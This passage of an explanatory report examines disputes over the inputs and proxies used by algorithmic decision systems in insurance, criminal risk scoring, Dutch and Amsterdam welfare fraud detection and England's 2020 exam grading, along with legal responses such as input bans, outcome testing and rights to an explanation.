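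Disclosing correlations has better experimental support. Goyal and colleagues found that it changed how participants judged a model whose bias they had missed, and that it worked best alongside a chart showing how the model used the input. A general warning that the model was biased changed little without a chart. However, an organisation can't disclose proxies it lacks the data to identify, and a model that reads whole files may have too many to list.

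It's also uncertain whether disclosure makes decisions fairer. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 Americans to make parole decisions based on the Broward data alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of how biased the AI supposedly was. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for black and white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points to 16.7 and then 11.1. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

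But participants judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and small samples can produce large accuracy gaps between groups by chance. Someone who was right 60% of the time for both groups would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Chance alone could therefore explain the whole improvement, although the researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of cases would not matter. The chart also wasn't easy to read, as participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the group it harmed 60% of the time.

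The remaining reply is to ask people again once they know about the proxies. A lender could report what share of people accept "university" as an input before and after learning that it partly reveals a borrower's sex. If approval fell from 80% to 40%, the lender could hardly keep citing the 80%. If it stayed at 80%, the figure would be much better evidence of acceptance, especially if women approved as often as men.

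The results of the second survey would depend heavily on who wrote the information. Nyarko and colleagues changed many people's minds about race with one short, one-sided passage. A lender could write an equally one-sided passage about why universities predict repayment. It would be fairer to use a text that the lender and its critics agreed on, and to include the results of outside tests. The lender would also have to repeat the survey after retraining the model if the new version relied more on the proxy.

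## What has happened when the inputs of real systems were disputed?

Five public disputes give some idea of whether people will act on their dislike of an input, which surveys can't show. They are a biased sample, because systems that people quietly tolerate rarely get reported on. In all five, people objected to at least one input or its source. They were usually also angry about other things, such as large errors or harsh penalties, and removing the disputed input rarely ended the argument.

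### Credit scores in American car insurance

In the early 1990s, American car insurers began to use credit scores to set prices, and some drivers saw their premiums double. *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (Kiviat, 2019) examines the argument that followed, using more than 6,600 pages of documents and 28 hours of recordings from regulators' and legislators' debates.

The insurers said the scores were fair to use because they predicted claims. Regulators at first doubted that the scores did this, partly because the companies treated their formulas as trade secrets, but most accepted it after several statistical studies. Policymakers still wanted to know why the scores worked, even though American insurance law generally treats a price as fair if it reflects what the customer will probably cost.

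The industry's explanation was that careless people both pay their bills late and drive badly. But the scores predict claims, not accidents. Arkansas's insurance commissioner pointed out that poorer people tend to choose policies that cover small losses and have to claim for damage that richer drivers would pay for themselves. On that explanation, insurers were charging people more for being poor. Policymakers were much more willing to let insurers penalise carelessness than poverty, even though the scores predicted claims equally well either way.

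They also asked how people came to have low scores. Some models counted missing data against a driver, although the lender had failed to report it. A Michigan legislator complained that his grandparents would pay more because they had always paid cash.

Legislators mostly responded by making exceptions. A model law, which 29 states adopted at least in part, requires insurers to make allowances for people whose credit suffered because of events such as serious illness, divorce or military service overseas. It also counts several mortgage enquiries within 30 days as one, because comparing lenders is sensible. Every state eventually restricted the use of credit scores in some way, but by 2016 only four had banned it. A ban would raise prices for drivers with good scores. When polls suggested that Oregon voters would approve a ban in 2006, the industry spent $5 million on a campaign and reversed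 public opinion.

This is the clearest of the five cases in which the input itself caused the dispute. It fits Kiviat's later survey, in which most people did not think it fair for car insurers to use credit scores. But drivers could object only because a federal law made companies tell them when their credit record had raised a price. Most companies that use personal data to set prices don't have to tell customers when this happens.

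The exceptions did little for racial minorities. In 2007, the Federal Trade Commission reported that more than a quarter of African Americans had scores in the lowest tenth and only 3% in the highest. The legislators who wrote the model law discussed this gap and decided not to address it. Many states banned race and income as inputs, but insurers said they had never collected them.

### Postcodes in criminal risk scores

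Richard Berk, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, built a model for Philadelphia's probation department that predicted who would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. According to *Black Box Justice* (Popp, 2017), the original version used race, as well as the racial makeup and median income of the person's ZIP code. In a test on 30,000 people, 322 faced such charges. The model flagged 1,764 people as dangerous, including 137 of the 322, so it found 43% of those charged but was wrong about 92% of the people it flagged.

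Many of those errors followed from the department's decision to treat missing a future killer as ten times as bad as wrongly flagging someone, a choice that had nothing to do with inputs. The department later reduced the ratio to two and a half to one because it couldn't supervise so many high-risk people.

The department dropped race and wealth before it started using the model in 2009. Leaving out race increased the model's errors by about 2%, compared with 12% for leaving out age. Berk still defended using people's addresses. He argued that if two burglars are otherwise identical, the one who lives in the more dangerous area is more likely to reoffend, and asked how many extra murders his critics would accept to ignore that. The number at stake depends on how much addresses improve the forecasts. Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist who evaluated the system, said in City & State Pennsylvania's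 *Should your race or ZIP code determine jail time?* (2016) that an input can improve a forecast without making a noticeable difference.

Critics objected that ZIP codes could act as proxies for race. David Robinson of the data ethics group Upturn added that police make more arrests in areas they patrol more heavily, so a model trained on arrests will send them back to the same places. Berk advised the city to include race and ZIP codes in a planned bail tool as well, but officials were inclined to leave both out.

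It's unclear whether the probation department stopped using ZIP codes. Barnes said it had dropped them in May 2016, but Popp wrote a year later that every version had used them. Berk later said Philadelphia's algorithms used no location data, according to a New York Times article reposted in Yale Class of 1964's *Dick Berk ’64 in NY Times article on algorithms in criminal justice*. Barnes helped test the system, so his account is probably right. But the department would not give City & State Pennsylvania a full list of inputs without a formal records request, so the people it scored could not easily find out.

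Pennsylvania legislators ordered a risk-assessment tool for sentencing in 2010, and the state's sentencing commission held 19 public hearings on it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania’s Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform*, an early version used the defendant's county. Black Pennsylvanians are much more likely than white ones to live in the two big urban counties, which are heavily policed. After people complained, the commission removed the county and began counting new convictions, instead of new arrests, as reoffending. The final version uses sex, age and criminal record.

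Opposition continued at hearings in August 2019, where former prisoners, civil rights advocates, lawyers and officials spoke against the tool (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). The commission approved it by seven votes to two the following month (WITF, 2019). Some critics now objected to the use of criminal records. Nyssa Taylor of the American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania pointed out that counties were already using tools with inputs closely related to race, including ZIP code, schooling and employment. County probation chiefs worried that the tool would slow cases.

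In the Regulatory Review essay, Asli Bashir argues that courts should punish people for what they have done, whereas judges using the tool are asked to consider what similar people went on to do. No change of inputs could meet this objection. Bashir nonetheless praises the commission for its openness and its willingness to make changes. The commission's critics evidently judged how well it had consulted them separately from whether the tool should exist.

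### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs. In 2013, the tax authority began using a model with dozens of inputs to predict which applications contained mistakes. From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one input was whether the applicant was Dutch. Each month, the model picked the 100 applications with the highest scores for an official to check by hand.

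Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the authority suspended payments to the parents it had selected, and that the official checking the case couldn't see why the model had picked it. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authority could demand all the money back because of a missing signature, and the total could be tens of thousands of euros. Officials were also under pressure to recover enough money to cover the cost of looking for fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

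Nobody had shown that nationality made the model more accurate. The authority had included it because of what officials had noticed in earlier checks, and the finance minister later accepted that there was no proper, objective basis for it. Nationality had some relevance, since foreigners must live in the country legally to get the benefit. But the data protection authority pointed out that the model could have used a more precise input, namely whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or a holder of a valid residence permit. In November 2021, it fined the minister €2.75 million for this and two other unlawful uses of nationality (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

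The model's use of nationality can't explain most of the harm, though. At 100 applications a month, the model would have picked about 3,100 during the period when it is known to have used nationality, and nationality made a difference in only some of those cases. But the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Officials also searched by nationality without the model. In 2014, they requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for benefits, and found 6,074 who had applied for childcare benefit. Removing nationality from the model would not have stopped those searches or softened the repayment rules.

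Denmark has had a similar dispute over a welfare fraud algorithm that relies on nationality to find people who have moved abroad while still claiming benefits. According to Fortune (2024), Amnesty reported that 90% of the cases opened because of the algorithm did not involve fraud, and called for a ban on the use of such data. An error rate that high would have been good reason to object to the algorithm whatever its inputs were.

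### Schools' past results in England

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had to award grades without exams. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual then calculated how many of each grade a school should get, based mainly on the school's results in the previous three years, with an adjustment for how well its current pupils had done in earlier exams. It assigned these grades in rank order, so if the calculation gave a school no A* in chemistry, its top-ranked chemistry pupil couldn't get one.

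Ofqual tested the method on the 2019 exams. Depending on the subject, it gave between about 27% and 68% of A-level pupils the grade they had earned, and most of the others were one grade out. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019 and had to rank the pupils by their real exam marks.

On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades came out lower than the teachers' grades. Pupils protested, and four days later the government gave everyone the teacher's grade if it was higher. The main complaint was that strong pupils were marked down because earlier pupils at their school had done poorly. Kiviat's respondents similarly objected to lumping different people together. Private schools also gained more top grades than state schools, partly because Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for very small classes, which are more common in private schools.

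The reaction was also stronger because many pupils lost university places and had few grounds for appeal. Ofqual published new rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours. Pupils could also find out what their teachers had recommended and see how much the algorithm had lowered their grades, whereas a defendant who gets a high risk score has nothing similar to compare it with.

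Teachers' grades weren't obviously more accurate than the algorithm's. The share of A-level entries awarded an A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38% in 2020, which is too big a jump to reflect better pupils. But people rarely object to getting a higher grade. Most of the 12,000 or so responses to Ofqual's public consultation in April 2020 had supported its general aims, but that support did not last beyond results day.

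### Amsterdam's attempt to do it properly

*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications to investigate. Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal when it designed the model. Smart Check had 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can examine, and hoped to find more real errors with fewer investigations. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

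The city also consulted its Participation Council, 15 people who included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 it still told the city to abandon the project. It objected to scoring people for suspicion at all, saying that the project affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and elected councillors learned of the project only in March 2023.

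In 2022, the city had found that the first version was biased against foreigners, even though nationality was not an input. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures:

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
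| Flagged applicants who had nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for foreigners by the first three measures, but worse for Dutch people by the fourth, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. These figures imply that investigators judged about 60% of the foreign applicants in the data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When the rates differ like this, a model can't perform equally well for both groups on every measure. But the rates came from investigators' opinions, which may have been biased.

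The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that wrongful investigations would be spread evenly. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, depending on whether the applicant had a Western nationality. This worked on the old data but made the model worse for parents. The city also had to use people's nationality to stop the model from scoring them as if nationality were an input.

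In the summer of 2023, the city tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than foreigners. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Some of this may have been chance, given the size of the trial. The model also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The city announced in November that it was stopping. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists the model as out of use, with an end date of September 2023.

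The city stopped because of the fraud model's results. The model's inputs were about as inoffensive as they could be, and removing more of them had not persuaded the people it would score to accept it. An appeal procedure might not have persuaded them either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

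Stopping didn't make the process fair, because Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch people. The Participation Council's Anke van der Vliet told reporters that her group had always said the old system discriminated.

### Rules that ban an input

The simplest legal response to a disputed input is to forbid it. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different prices if statistics justified it. The ban on pricing by sex took effect in December 2012. It is easy to enforce, and insurers can't get around the ban by showing that using sex improves accuracy.

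Banning an input does little to stop the use of proxies for it. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling let insurers use information correlated with sex if it is a real risk factor in its own right, such as the size of a car's engine. In 2015, the economist Stephen McDonald reported signs that British insurers had begun to base young drivers' premiums partly on whether their occupation was mostly male or mostly female. Occupation may affect how much people drive, so it is hard to tell whether insurers were using it as a risk factor in its own right or as a proxy for sex.

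Amnesty International wants Dutch law to go further and ban nationality and ethnicity "or proxies thereof" from the scoring of possible suspects. This could keep proxies out, but someone would have to decide which inputs count as proxies. Amsterdam voluntarily adopted something close to this ban, and its first model was still biased against foreigners.

The Dutch data protection authority used a more flexible test. European data protection law lets a public body use personal data for its official tasks only if doing so is necessary, so the authority asked whether a less intrusive input would have been enough. This test can rule out an input that isn't listed in any law. But it applies to one input at a time, so it may miss several harmless-looking inputs that together reveal someone's nationality.

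### Rules that test the results

Colorado's 2021 insurance law covers data from outside sources, such as credit scores and shopping habits, and the algorithms that use them. Insurers break the law if their use of such data is correlated with race, sex or another protected trait, disproportionately hurts a group defined by that trait, and does so by more than the data's connection to insurance costs can justify.

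In 2023, the state's insurance regulator drafted a test for life insurers. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and prices between groups. If a group's approval rate were at least five percentage points lower, or its prices at least 5% higher, the insurer would have to look for the inputs responsible. The state has also put rules on internal governance into force for life insurers, and in October 2025 it extended them to car and health insurers. The testing rule, the part of the system best able to find proxies, was still a draft at that point, so insurers didn't yet have to follow it.

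A test like this can detect a proxy that nobody has thought of, including one formed by a combination of inputs. Colorado's law takes insurance costs into account because a gap may also reflect a real difference in risk. Credit scores might well pass, since they predict claims within each racial group. That would not satisfy policymakers who think it wrong to charge people for the effects of past discrimination.

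Amsterdam's model passed the city's chosen test on old data but failed it on new applicants, which suggests that a single test before launch isn't enough. Another problem is that testers need to know or guess people's race or nationality. The EU's AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data under strict conditions to find and correct bias.

### Rights to an explanation

European law also gives people a right to know how an algorithm judged them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer had a right to an understandable explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula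 would not. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much to disclose. Eric Loomis, whose challenge to a secret risk formula failed in Wisconsin, had no comparable right.

This right applies to decisions made without real human involvement. In 2023, the same court ruled that a credit score counts as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that a human makes. This second right covers areas such as benefits, hiring, lending, and life and health insurance, but not car insurance. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for this right, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties on high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. Without those duties, organisations may lack the records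 they need to explain a decision well.

Explanations are best at exposing wrong facts and openly used inputs. With a proper explanation, a Dutch parent in 2017 would have learned that being foreign had raised their score, and might have found out about the missing signature in time to correct it. But an explanation covers only one person's case, which can't show a gap between groups. An applicant might learn that having four addresses counted against them without finding out that it counted against most foreigners. Goyal's chart of the inputs didn't help people spot the women's-college proxy either.

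The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since moved towards checking whole systems. In August 2025, it urgently asked the tax authority for a plan to test its automated selection tools against data protection law (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The regulator received the plan on 1 December and sent back its assessment (*Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026) in February 2026, more than seven years after the tax authority had stopped using nationality in its childcare model.
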